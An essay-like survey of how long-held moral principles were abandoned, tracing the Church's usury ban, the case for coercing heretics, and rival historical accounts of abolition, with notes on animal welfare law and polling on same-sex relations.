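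### Animals in law and professional opinion

The law now protects animals from some kinds of suffering but still generally treats them as property. A European Union treaty recognizes them as sentient beings, and a British act of 2022 extends that recognition to octopuses, crabs and lobsters. In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court ruled that five zoo elephants could not use habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention, because they are not persons. New York's highest court had ruled the same way about an elephant named Happy in 2022, with two of seven judges dissenting. In December 2025 the British government said it wanted farmers in England to move away from cages for laying hens and crates for sows.

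Scientists have largely abandoned the idea that animals are machines. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024), which hundreds of researchers have signed, finds strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. Philosophers disagree about what this means for how people should treat animals. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, 48% thought it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, and about 45% thought it was not.

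Most people who discuss Primatt's point about pain now accept it, but it remains unheeded in practice. Farmers raise and slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, a great many of them in crowded sheds.

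## Two comparison cases: lending at interest and forcing belief

People who list long-lived moral errors pick slavery or the subjection of women because opinion has turned against them. Such a list shows that a principle can survive centuries of criticism and still be wrong, but not how often this happens. Similarly, an engineer who studied only collapsed bridges would find that inspectors had passed most of them. She would learn something about what inspectors overlook, but she couldn't call inspection worthless without also counting the bridges that passed and are still standing.

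### Principles that still stand

The rule against deliberately killing the innocent has had critics for as long as slavery has had them. Aristotle wanted a law against rearing deformed infants. In John's Gospel, the high priest Caiaphas argues that one man should die to save the whole nation. In 1884, two English sailors told a court that they had killed and eaten a dying cabin boy to save three lives in an open boat. The judges convicted them of murder, though the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison. McCloskey's thought experiment about a sheriff who frames one man to save several others raises the same difficulty. Most people who take these cases seriously still accept the rule, usually with amendments, such as a distinction between intending a death and foreseeing one.

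The rule against murder has survived, but it now protects more people than it once did. Romans who condemned murder left unwanted newborns to die, so anyone counting the principles that survived would have to decide whether the Roman rule and ours are the same principle. A defender of slavery in 1500 could also have said that his principle had outlived its critics.

A fair sample requires choosing the principles before looking at what became of them. One could take every ruling in the part of *Summa Theologiae* that deals with particular virtues and vices, where Aquinas lists objections to each, and follow them all to the present. The sample would include rulings that most readers would still accept, such as his rules against killing the innocent, giving false witness and hiding defects in goods for sale, and his permission for a starving man to take food, along with rulings on usury, heresy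 and sex that most would not accept. The compiler would have to decide in advance how much criticism counts as scrutiny and how far people can amend a principle before it becomes a different one, and would also need a way to judge the principles other than by present opinion. Even then, the sample would omit principles that critics had discredited before the thirteenth century.

The ban on lending at interest and the principle that belief may be forced were also eventually rejected, so adding them to slavery does not correct for selecting only rejected principles. They are useful for telling rival explanations apart. Rich men had reasons to want the ban on interest lifted, and the economy around it changed. Some defenders of religious coercion had suffered it themselves.

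### The ban on charging for a loan

Usury now means excessive interest. For medieval theologians it meant any charge for a loan, however small. Aquinas gives the best-known argument for the ban in *Of the Sin of Usury*, a question of *Summa Theologiae*:

1. We use some things, such as wine and wheat, only by using them up.
2. Whoever lends such a thing hands over the thing itself, so he has no separate use of it left to sell.
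3. Money is a thing of this kind, because its proper use is to be spent.
4. So a lender who wants his money back and a fee for its use is charging twice for one thing, or selling something that does not exist.

A house is different because a tenant can live in it without destroying it, so the owner may charge rent. Aquinas likewise allows a fee for lending coins for display, since the borrower does not spend them. He answers the objection that borrowers pay willingly by saying that they do so only because they need the money and cannot get it otherwise.

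The argument shows that a lender cannot sell the use of a coin apart from the coin, but not that a hundred coins today are worth no more than a hundred coins next year. Aquinas needs the second claim to conclude that repaying the same sum makes the exchange equal, yet he comes close to denying it. He lets a seller accept less than the just price to get his money sooner, but calls it usury to ask more than the just price because the buyer will pay later. In both cases, the parties value money now above the same sum later. Aquinas could reply that a seller who accepts less only gives up something of his own, while one who asks more takes what he is not owed, but that reply assumes that waiting is worth nothing.

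### Exceptions

Aquinas let a lender agree on compensation for a loss that the loan caused him. He did not let the lender charge for profit he might otherwise have made, because nobody should sell what he does not yet have and may never get. But Advent (2024), in *Usury and Interest*, points to an earlier passage of the *Summa*, on theft and late payment, where Aquinas says that anyone who keeps a person from a gain he was on the way to making owes him compensation, though less than the full gain. Later theologians developed this concession. In the fifteenth century Antoninus, archbishop of the banking city of Florence, allowed a charge for forgone profit in some circumstances.

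In the seventeenth century, the Spanish cardinal Juan de Lugo set three conditions for charging for a loan: the loan must really have cost the lender a profit, the charge must not exceed what that profit was worth, and the borrower must not pay it in advance. A century later, Alphonsus Liguori extended the exception to a man who lived entirely by lending, provided he would otherwise have put his money into honest trade. Liguori also allowed a charge for giving up the mere chance to invest, reasoning that a man who is unsure whether he will go fishing tomorrow may still ask to be paid for promising not to.

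Merchants could also use the triple contract, a set of three contracts that together amount to a loan at interest. Many theologians thought each one lawful on its own. Aquinas had allowed the first, a partnership, because the investor kept ownership of his money and bore the risk. Suppose a merchant expects to make 12 per cent. An investor becomes his partner, gives up 4 points of the profit to insure his capital, and gives up 3 more in return for a fixed payment, which leaves him a guaranteed 5 per cent. Johann Eck, later famous as Luther's opponent, defended the arrangement in a public debate at Bologna in 1515. Sixtus V condemned partnerships with guaranteed capital in 1586, but theologians found narrow readings of his decree. Vismara traces Jesuit arguments about lending over three centuries. Opponents replied that a partner earns his profit by bearing risk, so he cannot sell the risk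 and keep the profit. The reply is fair, but it implies that lending at interest is wrong because the lender bears no risk, and Aquinas does not mention risk in his argument about wine.

### From Calvin to the Roman rulings

Calvin attacked the argument itself. In a letter of 1545 he agreed that money locked in a chest is barren, but pointed out that nobody borrows money to lock it up. A borrower can use it to buy a field, which yields a crop. Calvin still thought it wrong to charge the poor. His follower Salmasius, a French scholar at Leiden, developed this view into a systematic code, as Arthur Vermeersch, a Belgian Jesuit, recounts in the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Usury* (1912).

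Some Catholics, including Pope Benedict XIV's friend Scipio Maffei, took up similar views. Benedict answered in 1745 with the encyclical *Vix pervenit*, addressed to the bishops of Italy. He wrote that any gain from the loan itself is usury, even if the gain is moderate and the borrower is rich and plans to invest the money profitably. He granted that circumstances outside the loan can justify a charge, but called it false and rash to suppose that such circumstances are always present.

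Bentham could publish his criticism of the usury laws, unlike his essay on sex. He wrote *Defence of Usury* in Russia in 1787, and Landsburg, in *Bentham on Usury*, calls it an immediate success. Bentham argued that nobody should stop a sane adult, acting freely and with his eyes open, from borrowing on whatever terms he thinks fit. He also joked that Aristotle, who had called interest unnatural, must have searched coins for reproductive organs without finding any. He added that a borrowed coin could still buy a ram and two ewes, which would probably produce lambs by the end of the year. Aquinas had already considered Bentham's main point, that the borrower consents, and had answered that need compels the borrower. That answer is convincing for a hungry peasant, but hardly for a merchant raising capital.

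By then most Catholic lenders could claim an exception, and confessors wanted to know what to tell the rest. In replies beginning in 1830, the Holy Office told confessors not to disturb lenders who took moderate interest, as long as those lenders were ready to obey any later decision. No doctrinal decision followed. Vermeersch wrote in the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Interest* (1910) that a lender could now ask moderate interest without checking whether he had lost anything by lending, and he reported elsewhere that the Holy See earned interest on its own funds.

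### Did only the facts change?

Vermeersch thought the Church had been right both to ban lending at interest and to allow it later. When there was little to invest in, he argued, a lender gave up nothing by lending to a solvent borrower, and even benefited because the borrower guarded his money against loss. Once anyone could invest, having money available became valuable in itself, and a lender could fairly charge for parting with it. If this is right, the ban had merit under conditions that later changed, and its long survival is no cause for embarrassment.

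Much of this is plausible. In a village where people borrowed to get through a bad harvest, most interest probably came from somebody's misfortune, and a rule against it protected borrowers. The exceptions to the rule also grew roughly as commerce grew.

But the argument for the ban, that the only proper use of money is to spend it, applies as much to a modern city as to a village. Aquinas knew that people invested with merchants, and he approved of it. He rejected claims for forgone profit because profit is uncertain, not because opportunities were rare. Benedict explicitly condemned charging even a rich borrower who had a profitable plan for the money. Even in a village, grain is worth more in spring than just after the harvest. Under medieval canon law, a merchant who had meant to keep his grain until spring but sold it in autumn could ask the spring price, less the cost of storage. So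 the change in the economy may justify the old verdict on many medieval loans, but not the principle that every charge for a loan is unjust in itself.

Jozef-Ernest van Roey, later a Belgian cardinal, also tried to save the principle in 1903. As Advent explains, he argued that opportunities for profit had become so common that anyone who intends to profit justly can be presumed to forgo a gain by lending. The old doctrine then stays true, and only its application has changed. This is consistent even with Benedict, since an exception could have been rare in 1745 and universal by 1903. Advent defends the tradition's consistency but says in a note that he rejects its theory of usury. The difficulty is that the principle now forbids very little. It has kept its wording but lost most of its applications, like the Holy Office's 1866 statement on slavery.

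Some Catholics want to restore the old applications of the usury teaching. Thomas Storck says in *Is Usury Still a Sin?*, published in The Distributist Review, that the Church has never changed its teaching and that one can still reasonably argue that usury is unjust in itself. Brian McCall objects that a bank forgoes nothing when it creates the money it lends. Advent answers that banks lend out their deposits, though economists at the Bank of England wrote in 2014 that making a loan creates a deposit.

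Self-interest explains the long acceptance of the ban on interest less well than it explains the acceptance of slavery, since bankers and merchants gained from each exception to the ban. A better explanation is the assumption that a sum of money has the same value whenever it is paid. Scholastics on both sides of the argument over exceptions accepted this, so they argued about what a lender had lost, not whether he could charge for time.

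### Heretics and counterfeiters

The Council of Vienne ruled in 1311 that anyone who obstinately maintained that usury was no sin should be punished as a heretic. The ban on interest was thus protected by another long-lived principle, that rulers may use force to keep people in the true faith.

Augustine gave this principle its classic defence in a letter of 408. He had once believed that the Church should use only argument against the Donatists, North African Christians who had broken with the Catholics. He changed his mind when he saw that imperial laws worked, and that many people they had frightened into the Church were later glad of it. He compared coercion to tying up a feverish man who is about to run off a cliff. He wrote that threats without teaching would be tyranny, but that teaching alone could not overcome the sluggishness of habit. He also quoted the parable in which a host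 tells his servant to compel people to come in to a feast. He opposed executing Donatists.

Aquinas distinguished heretics from people who had never been Christians. He held that nobody may force Jews or pagans to believe, because belief is an act of will, and he thought it contrary to natural justice to baptise Jewish children against their parents' wishes. But he thought heretics could be forced to keep the faith because they had already accepted it, just as people can be forced to keep a promise. Rulers executed counterfeiters for corrupting money, which only supports bodily life. Aquinas concluded that rulers had more reason to execute heretics who persisted after warnings, because heretics corrupt the faith that gives life to the soul.

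The distinction gave Jewish families limited protection. In 1747 Benedict XIV repeated the rule about their children, but added that if someone had baptised a child wrongly, Christians must keep it from its parents and bring it up in the faith.

The weak point in the comparison with counterfeiters is that Catholics and heretics had no test of doctrine that both would accept. An official can weigh a coin and assay its metal, and even the forger would accept the result. Sebastian Castellio, a French Protestant teaching in Basel, came close to saying this in 1554, after Geneva had burned Michael Servetus for denying the Trinity, with Calvin's support. Castellio wrote that after much thought he could find no meaning for "heretic" except someone with whom we disagree. A person considered orthodox in one city was a heretic in the next, so a traveller would need to change his religion as he changed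 his money. But gold coins were good everywhere, and he thought a few parts of Christianity were too, such as belief in God and the duty to live well. In a reply to Calvin, he added that killing a man does not defend a doctrine but only kills a man. The reply was not printed until 1612, almost fifty years after Castellio's death.

### Bayle reverses the roles

Louis XIV withdrew the legal protection of French Protestants in 1685. Many Protestants had approved of force against heretics, Christianity Today notes, yet they complained bitterly when Louis used it on them. Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant exile in Rotterdam whose brother had died in a French prison, based an argument on this reversal of roles in *Philosophical Commentary on the Words of the Gospel*.

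Bayle supposes that God has commanded people to establish the truth by fire and sword, and asks what a Socinian, a Christian who denies the Trinity, should do on learning of the command. The Socinian sincerely believes that his own religion is true. If he does nothing, he disobeys what he takes to be God's order, and Bayle holds that acting against conscience is the worst of sins, other things being equal. So the Socinian must persecute Catholics and Calvinists, just as they must persecute him. Bayle compares him to a servant who is ordered to destroy the wolves on an estate and kills the foxes by mistake. The master would blame this servant less than he would blame one who understood the order and left the wolves alone. But if every sect must persecute every other, the command leads to general slaughter, so Bayle concludes that God cannot have given it.

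One reply was that the Socinian would do better to convert. Bayle agreed, but pointed out that nobody can adopt the truth until he sees that it is true. Another reply was that the true Church has a right to coerce, which the others usurp. This is logically sound, since a policeman may arrest people even though a lunatic who believes himself a policeman may not.

Bayle's reversal shows that the reply assumes an independent way to tell who holds the true faith. We can check who is a policeman without settling the dispute that led to the arrest, but Augustine, Aquinas and Calvin had no comparable check, because the true faith was what they and their opponents disagreed about. Each believed he could use force because he was right, yet thought it an outrage when somebody equally certain did the same. As long as persecuted sects objected only that the wrong people were being persecuted, they shared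 the assumption that made persecution look reasonable.

Taken by itself, the reversal proves too much, because if error has every right that truth has, it would seem wrong to force sincere slaveholders to free anyone. Bayle therefore needed other arguments. He held that magistrates may punish people who harm others, even when those people act on conscience. He also answered Augustine's comparison by arguing that tying up a feverish man saves his life whether or not he consents, but no one can save a heretic's soul without his consent, and forcing him to recite a creed he disbelieves only adds hypocrisy to his error.

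### Locke and Proast

Locke relied on a similar point in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689). He argued that governments work by force, and force cannot produce belief, so it is irrational for them to try to save souls. Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, replied a year later. He agreed that force cannot produce belief directly, but argued that moderate penalties can make people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore, and they may then come to believe. Augustine had said much the same about habit. Proast seems to have been right, since people do sometimes come to believe sincerely in what they first took up under pressure.

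Locke answered in three more letters, the last unfinished at his death. He asked why Proast wanted to penalise dissenters but not the many Anglicans who had never examined their religion either. He also fell back on a version of Bayle's argument. Proast gave the right to use force only to rulers who held the true religion, but every ruler thinks that he does, and can act only on what he believes. In practice, Proast's rule would therefore license every ruler to use force, including the majority who were in error by Proast's own standards. The argument about roles survived an objection that badly damaged the argument about belief. Locke still refused to tolerate atheists, because he thought promises and oaths could not bind them.

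### Reversal or development

The Second Vatican Council declared in December 1965 that every person has a right to be free from coercion in religious matters, within the limits of public order. The council based this right on human dignity and held that people keep it even if they neglect their duty to seek the truth, so being right about religion no longer justified coercing others.

Noonan compares this change with others in *A Church That Can and Cannot Change*. As Commonweal summarises his findings, the Church came to forbid owning people, which it had allowed, to condemn burning heretics, which it had endorsed, and to permit lending at interest, which it had called intrinsically wrong. If the earlier teachings were errors, some were too lax and others too strict. In a review also titled *A Church That Can And Cannot Change*, Swaner takes Noonan to have shown that the Church now regards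 the old teachings as mistaken. The publisher's synopsis, which Powell's reproduces, emphasises learning through experience and empathy. Empathy fits the changes on slavery and persecution well but the change on usury badly, because the theologians who relaxed that ban attended more to lenders' losses than to debtors' suffering.

In *Development or Reversal?*, his review in First Things, Dulles disputes Noonan's whole account. He holds that moral principles stay constant while the rules that apply them vary with society. He says the Church refined its teaching on usury for a new economy and still condemns exorbitant interest. He also says the nineteenth-century popes who attacked liberty of conscience were opposing governments that seized church schools and suppressed religious orders. The council claimed only a civil immunity from force, not a right to teach error, and Dulles says the rule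 against coercing consciences never changed. He adds that Noonan's reading of the council is much like that of Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre, who went into schism because he thought the council had departed from constant teaching.

The debate matters to Catholics partly because of contraception. If the Church has reversed itself on usury, it might also reverse itself on contraception. Noonan had advised the papal commission that studied contraception in the 1960s. Grisez, who had helped the commission's minority, accepts in *Christian Moral Principles* that moral doctrine develops, but insists that simply contradicting an earlier teaching does not develop it.

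That test is useful because anyone can find continuity by describing a principle vaguely enough. A defender of slavery could say that he had always believed in treating people as their nature deserves. On usury, van Roey's reading just about passes Grisez's test. Religious coercion is a harder case. Dulles's constant rule protected Jews and pagans, but Aquinas expressly denied that protection to heretics. In 1520 Leo X condemned 41 statements by Luther, including the claim that burning heretics is against the will of the Spirit. A defender can point out that Leo condemned the list as a whole, as heretical, false or merely offensive to pious ears. He didn't say which description fitted which statement, so Luther's claim might have been true and only offensive.

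## What historical studies say ended these principles

Noonan and Dulles disagree about whether a principle changed. Historians and philosophers who agree that one did still disagree about why. *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, by Klenk, O'Neill and Arora, lists several proposed causes, including anomalies in a moral code, new ideas of honour, economic conditions, art and individual people's efforts. Much of the evidence comes from the end of slavery, so rival authors are often explaining the same events.

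### Bias and resistance

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives abstract argument little credit for abolition. She wants to call abolition progress without assuming that her own side was right, so she examines how the change came about. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she argues that a new norm deserves more trust if people reached it by reducing a bias or by experimenting with a different way of living. In a Prindle Institute podcast interview, *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she compares such corrections to placebos and blinding in a drug trial, which make a result more reliable without proving it true.

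In *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015), Anderson concludes that the arguments white American abolitionists put to slaveholders left the slaveholders' bias largely intact. Slaveholders already accepted the golden rule, but they took it to mean that a master should treat slaves kindly, as he would reasonably wish to be treated if he were a slave. They gave the same answer when asked to imagine being enslaved. Reflective equilibrium, the method of revising one's beliefs until they are consistent, did not clearly favour the abolitionists either. White people on both sides tended to believe that the Bible settled moral questions, that some people ought to obey others, and that Black people were inferior, and a slaveholder could make these beliefs consistent while still owning slaves.

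Anderson thinks organised resistance achieved what these arguments could not. Defenders of slavery claimed at great length that slaves were better off than northern wage workers. But she points out that slaves kept escaping to the north, and free workers did not go south to become slaves. Slaves also broke tools and walked off plantations, while abolitionists petitioned and boycotted sugar. John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", was deeply religious when he captained slave ships and had no scruples about it. According to *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a University of Bath report of a lecture by Anderson, he came to look back in horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. He published his pamphlet against it in 1788, more than thirty years after his last slaving voyage.

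Slaveholders could still dismiss resistance, as they could any other evidence. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in Louisiana, claimed that slaves who ran away had a disease he called "drapetomania". Anderson can answer that resistance also disrupts business, so owners have to respond to it even after explaining it away. That seems right, but disruption then works partly as pressure, which can change what people do without improving their judgment.

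She finds bias among abolitionists too. Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights at once but was willing to make slaves wait decades for freedom. He feared the effects of sudden freedom on slaves, but he did not make women wait until they had caught up on the education men had denied them.

### A slaveholder who changed his mind

One of Anderson's cases, the South Carolina slaveholder William Henry Brisbane, seems at first to count against her argument. Brisbane was a Baptist minister who owned more than thirty people and edited a newspaper that attacked religious critics of slavery. In 1835 he read the antislavery arguments of Francis Wayland, a northern Baptist and the president of Brown University. Furman University's *Furman's Legacy of Slavery* recounts that Brisbane tried to refute Wayland and failed, and that the more he studied the Bible, the less he could reconcile it with slavery.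 He freed his slaves. According to Civil War Baptists' *Baptists and the American Civil War*, his family and friends scorned him, a mob threatened him, and he left for Cincinnati in 1838. During the Civil War he returned as a federal tax commissioner and confiscated his old neighbours' plantations.

An argument did change Brisbane's mind, and he lost a great deal as a result. But other slaveholders could also read Wayland, whose textbook, *Elements of Moral Science*, sold more than 100,000 copies by the end of the century, according to GFM Archives. Richard Fuller, another slaveholding Baptist minister from Brisbane's district, debated slavery with Wayland in a series of public letters that appeared as a book in 1845. Fuller held that what God had sanctioned in the Old Testament and permitted in the New could not be a sin. Wayland also took Scripture as decisive, and he wrote in his textbook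 that slaves owed their masters obedience. Brisbane and Fuller read the same Bible and the same critic but reached opposite conclusions, so Wayland's argument alone can't explain the difference.

Anderson could add that organised campaigning against slavery gave Brisbane a reason to read Wayland closely. In the summer of 1835, northern abolitionists posted thousands of pamphlets to the South, a Charleston mob burned them, and proslavery editors had critics to answer.

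A more serious objection is that Anderson draws a general rule from very few cases. She concludes that correcting the biases of powerful people takes mass resistance that includes the oppressed. Yet in 1792 Denmark decided to end its slave trade on the advice of a government commission, without a popular campaign, and the minister behind the decision owned plantations. Legislatures have also passed laws to protect children and animals, who cannot organise. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told the 80,000 Hours podcast that enslaved people had always done whatever they could to get free, long before there was an organised abolition movement. He also mentions West African princes who were captured and shipped to the Americas, got home, and went straight back to trading slaves. Resistance and the experience of being enslaved may both be necessary, but neither explains why slavery ended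 when it did.

### A workable alternative

Pleasants (2018), who studies the social structure of moral revolutions, thinks the main obstacle to rejecting slavery was practical. On his account, people took slavery to be natural and unavoidable for most of history, and it is hard to condemn a practice effectively when nobody can imagine doing without it. Wage labour made slavery look dispensable, and states dismantled most of it within about a century of the first radical criticism. Aristotle had partly seen the point when he remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves.

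Quakers lived in both Pennsylvania and Barbados. In Pennsylvania, slaves were a small part of the population and did work that poor white people also did. In Barbados, the whole economy depended on slaves. Brown observes that the Pennsylvania Quakers eventually made opposition to slaveholding part of their identity, while those in Barbados never became significant abolitionists. Since both groups shared a faith, dependence on slavery probably accounts for much of the difference.

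However, people could see an alternative to slavery long before they abolished it. Most labourers in Bodin's France and Locke's England were free. Adam Smith taught that slave labour was the most expensive kind, and that masters preferred it because they loved to dominate. *Gewgaws, Baubles, Frivolous Objects, and Trinkets* (Garrett, 2025) shows how Smith combined economic, psychological and moral reasons to explain why slavery persisted. If Smith was right, seeing a cheaper substitute is not enough to make masters give up slavery.

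The Caribbean after emancipation raises a further difficulty for both Anderson and Pleasants. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments in living without slavery. People at the time also saw it this way, and in 1853 the Westminster Review wrote of England's "great philanthropic experiment". According to *A New System of Restraint*, abolitionists and British officials had agreed that the freed people of Jamaica should keep growing export crops, and that some new form of coercion should make them do so. Many freed people preferred to farm their own plots, and sugar output roughly halved. Planters recruited labourers from India and China, and History in Focus describes disappointment on all sides.

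Free labour in Jamaica did badly as a way to produce sugar, but the experiment showed clearly that many freed people would not work on plantations if they had a choice. Anderson argues that their disputes over the terms of work shaped how everyone came to understand freedom. In *The Mighty Experiment* (2002), the historian Seymour Drescher finds that much British opinion had judged emancipation an economic failure by mid-century, yet Parliament did not bring slavery back, so by then the belief that slavery was wrong did not depend on how well free labour worked.

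### Honour

Kwame Anthony Appiah agrees that argument was not enough, but he attributes the change to new ideas of honour. In *The Honor Code* (2010) he studies duelling in Britain, footbinding in China and Atlantic slavery. According to The New York Review of Books, he found that people had long made moral arguments against all three without changing anyone's behaviour.

Duelling is Appiah's clearest case. The law forbade it and the churches condemned it, but as New Humanist notes, society expected a gentleman to fight if he felt insulted. In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, exchanged shots with the Earl of Winchilsea. A generation later the English duel was practically extinct, though nobody had found a new argument against it. Appiah suggests that duelling began to make gentlemen look ridiculous as the aristocracy lost its standing, newspapers wrote about duels and humbler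 men imitated them. In Times Higher Education's *Unshackling a great notion*, he draws the lesson that moral exhortation will not stop honour killings, but that people can turn honour against them, as a Pakistani lawyer did by asking what kind of honour it is to kill an unarmed woman.

Duelling suits Appiah's theory partly because its critics had largely won the argument already, though their objections went unheeded. The case therefore reveals little about principles whose defenders had answers that satisfied learned people. Slavery fits the theory less neatly. *Honor and Moral Revolution* accepts that honour mattered but treats it as a form of moral respect. It describes British workers who already believed that slavery was wrong and, to be consistent, protested against American slavery as an affront to their honour. Honour explains why they acted, but not why they held that belief. *The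 Dynamics of Moral Revolutions* goes further and argues that honour codes cannot explain what Appiah uses them to explain. A change in an honour code does seem to need its own explanation, which may be an argument.

### Ignorance

Michele Moody-Adams doubts that people in the past were unable to see what was wrong with slavery, as the philosopher Michael Slote had said of the ancient Greeks. In *Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance* (1994) she argues that much apparent cultural blindness is affected ignorance, which means choosing not to know what one can and should know. People may avoid asking questions whose answers they would have to act on, or call torture by a milder name. Between 1836 and 1844, for example, the United States House of Representatives had rules that set aside antislavery petitions without debate. Since people seldom justify a practice nobody questions, Brown's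 observation that defences of slavery imply earlier doubts about it also supports her view.

Her account is hard to test on individuals, because a diary may read the same whether its writer never wondered about slavery or deliberately avoided wondering. It works best for people like Las Casas. In 1516 he could have asked how the Portuguese obtained their captives, and he later blamed himself for not asking.

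In *The Racial Contract* (1997) and later essays, Charles Mills describes ignorance that people do not choose. A white child in a racial order learns concepts such as "savage", inherits a selective history, and hears some people's testimony but not others'. He can reason honestly from what he has learned and still reach the wrong answer. Southern courts, for example, generally did not let Black witnesses testify against white defendants, so official records of violence on plantations came mostly from white people. Hume's parrot comparison shows a similar habit in a philosopher who owned no plantation. Mills explains better than Moody-Adams why sincere people made the same mistakes, but he has more trouble explaining why some white people with the same upbringing did not. His theory is also about race, so it does not explain Aristotle's errors.

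### The case for reasoning

Michael Huemer thinks these accounts leave out people's gradual discovery of moral truths. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), he notes that over several centuries many societies have moved in the same direction on slavery, torture, conquest and the status of women. He argues that separate local causes would be unlikely to produce such a consistent trend, but that we would expect it if people were discovering moral truths. In his account, a few people with unusual insight notice an error and press for reform, and the next generation grows up slightly less biased.

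But these societies did not change independently. European empires and trading partners spread laws and ideas around the world, so fifty countries that agree may have learned from two or three. Growing wealth might also explain a trend across many issues. Huemer also has to avoid choosing his examples from the changes that liberals already welcome.

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer describes how reasoning could have an effect of its own, comparing it to an escalator that takes people further than they meant to go. People who defend their conduct to their neighbours must give reasons that do not merely favour themselves, and those reasons may also apply to strangers. Primatt's step from skin colour to intelligence is a good example. But Thomas Taylor extended the same reasoning from women to animals and expected his readers to laugh, so people can evidently stop following an argument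 when they dislike where it leads.

In *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002), the political scientist Neta Crawford uses government records to look for the effects of ethical argument in the long debate over colonialism, including slavery and forced labour. She finds that critics first made a practice seem less normal, then less legitimate, and then proposed something to replace it. Officials who once took forced labour for granted began to excuse it, then regulate it and finally forbid it. Her best evidence is that colonial powers gave up practices that were still profitable. Governments may use moral language to justify decisions they have made for other reasons, but if they need it to satisfy the public, some of the public must already care about the argument.

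### The case for old rules

Conservatives in the tradition of Edmund Burke would give more credit to the principles themselves. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Burke distrusts each person's private stock of reason, because it is small, and advises people to draw on what he calls "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, later gave this idea a mechanism:

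1. People in different groups follow different rules, often without knowing what the rules are for.
2. Groups whose rules help them to cooperate prosper, and other people join or copy them.
3. So rules that last tend to contain knowledge that no individual has, and a critic who sees no point in a rule may simply have missed it.

This is a good reason for caution. It fits the ban on interest fairly well, since the ban may have protected poor borrowers even if theologians misunderstood why. Defenders of traditional sexual morality can make a similar case based on the interests of children.

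But the mechanism selects for a group's success, and a group can succeed at the expense of some of its members. Slavery may have made Athens richer, and the slaves' losses did not stop other cities from copying it. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek himself values moral rules that people follow voluntarily, because some can then break them and others can see what happens. Masters held slaves by force, and England hanged men for sodomy, so neither rule was tested that way. Burke did not think slavery's age justified it either, and in 1780 he drafted a code to regulate and gradually end slavery and the slave trade.

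### Testing the accounts on British abolition

In May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end Britain's slave trade. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) says nobody could have predicted how quickly their movement would spread. Drescher has gathered figures on its petitions. Manchester alone, a town of about 50,000 people, sent Parliament a petition with more than 10,000 names that winter. By 1792 there were 519 petitions with almost 400,000 names. War with revolutionary France then made popular movements look dangerous, and Parliament did not abolish the trade until 1807. In 1833, when it voted to end slavery in most of the empire, it received about 5,000 petitions with well over a million names.

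In *Moral Capital* (2006), Brown asks why Britons turned against slavery when they did, given that arguments against it had been in print for decades. His broad answer, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, is the American Revolution and its aftermath. During the war, Britons and Americans had accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty, and after losing it many Britons wanted to prove that theirs was the more virtuous nation. The loss of the mainland colonies also deprived West Indian planters of powerful allies. Brown says that antislavery ideals were not enough and that the change had to feel useful to important people, though he now gives new moral ideas more weight than he once did.

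Drescher's figures make it hard to explain abolition by economic interest. The Trinidadian historian Eric Williams had argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery once the sugar colonies were in decline. In *Econocide* (1977), Drescher showed that these colonies accounted for a larger share of British trade just before 1807 than in the 1770s. In 1833 Parliament voted slaveholders £20 million in compensation, around 40% of the government's yearly spending, and gave the slaves nothing. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that suppressing the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years.

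The petitions also suggest a way to reconcile Anderson with those who credit argument. Most of the people who signed owned no slaves and lived far from any plantation, so they had less at stake than slaveholders did. Parliament outvoted the slaveholders and compensated them without waiting for them to change their minds. Anderson may therefore be right that argument failed with slaveholders, and Crawford may be right that it worked on the public. Enslaved people also affected the outcome. Tens of thousands of them rose up in Jamaica at Christmas 1831, and the brutal suppression that followed persuaded many in Britain that gradual reform would not work. The planters then lost many of their seats in Parliament through an electoral reform in 1832.

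Brown thinks abolition was unlikely. He knows of no slaveholding society that gave up slavery simply because it had grown tired of it, though he admits that nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise. A summary of the interview by 80,000 Hours adds that if abolition had been inevitable, several independent movements should have arisen over the centuries, whereas only one lasted. This is some evidence against inevitability, but one would also expect a single movement if the cause happened only once, as industrialisation did, and the first success may have made later movements unnecessary. Two other facts are equally strong evidence. Smith told his students in the 1760s that slavery would hardly ever be abolished everywhere, and France abolished slavery in 1794 but restored it in 1802 and kept it until 1848.

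### Who changed their minds about same-sex relations

Opinion polls, unlike petitions, can show whether views shifted because people changed their minds or because they died and others replaced them. Since 1973 the General Social Survey has asked American adults whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong. Jean Twenge, Ryne Sherman and Brooke Wells reported in 2016 that 11% answered "not wrong at all" in 1973 and 13% in 1990, but 49% in 2014. Almost all of the change came within 24 years, too short a time for one generation to replace another.

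Researchers can separate changes of mind from generational replacement by following people born in the same years from one survey to the next. If nobody changed their mind, each birth group would keep giving the same answers, and the average would move only as older groups died and younger ones came of age. Dawn Baunach did this in 2011 with the survey's question on same-sex marriage. She attributed about two thirds of the change between 1988 and 2006 to people changing their minds, and a third to generational replacement. Her figures are about the legal right to marry, which someone can support while thinking the relationship wrong.

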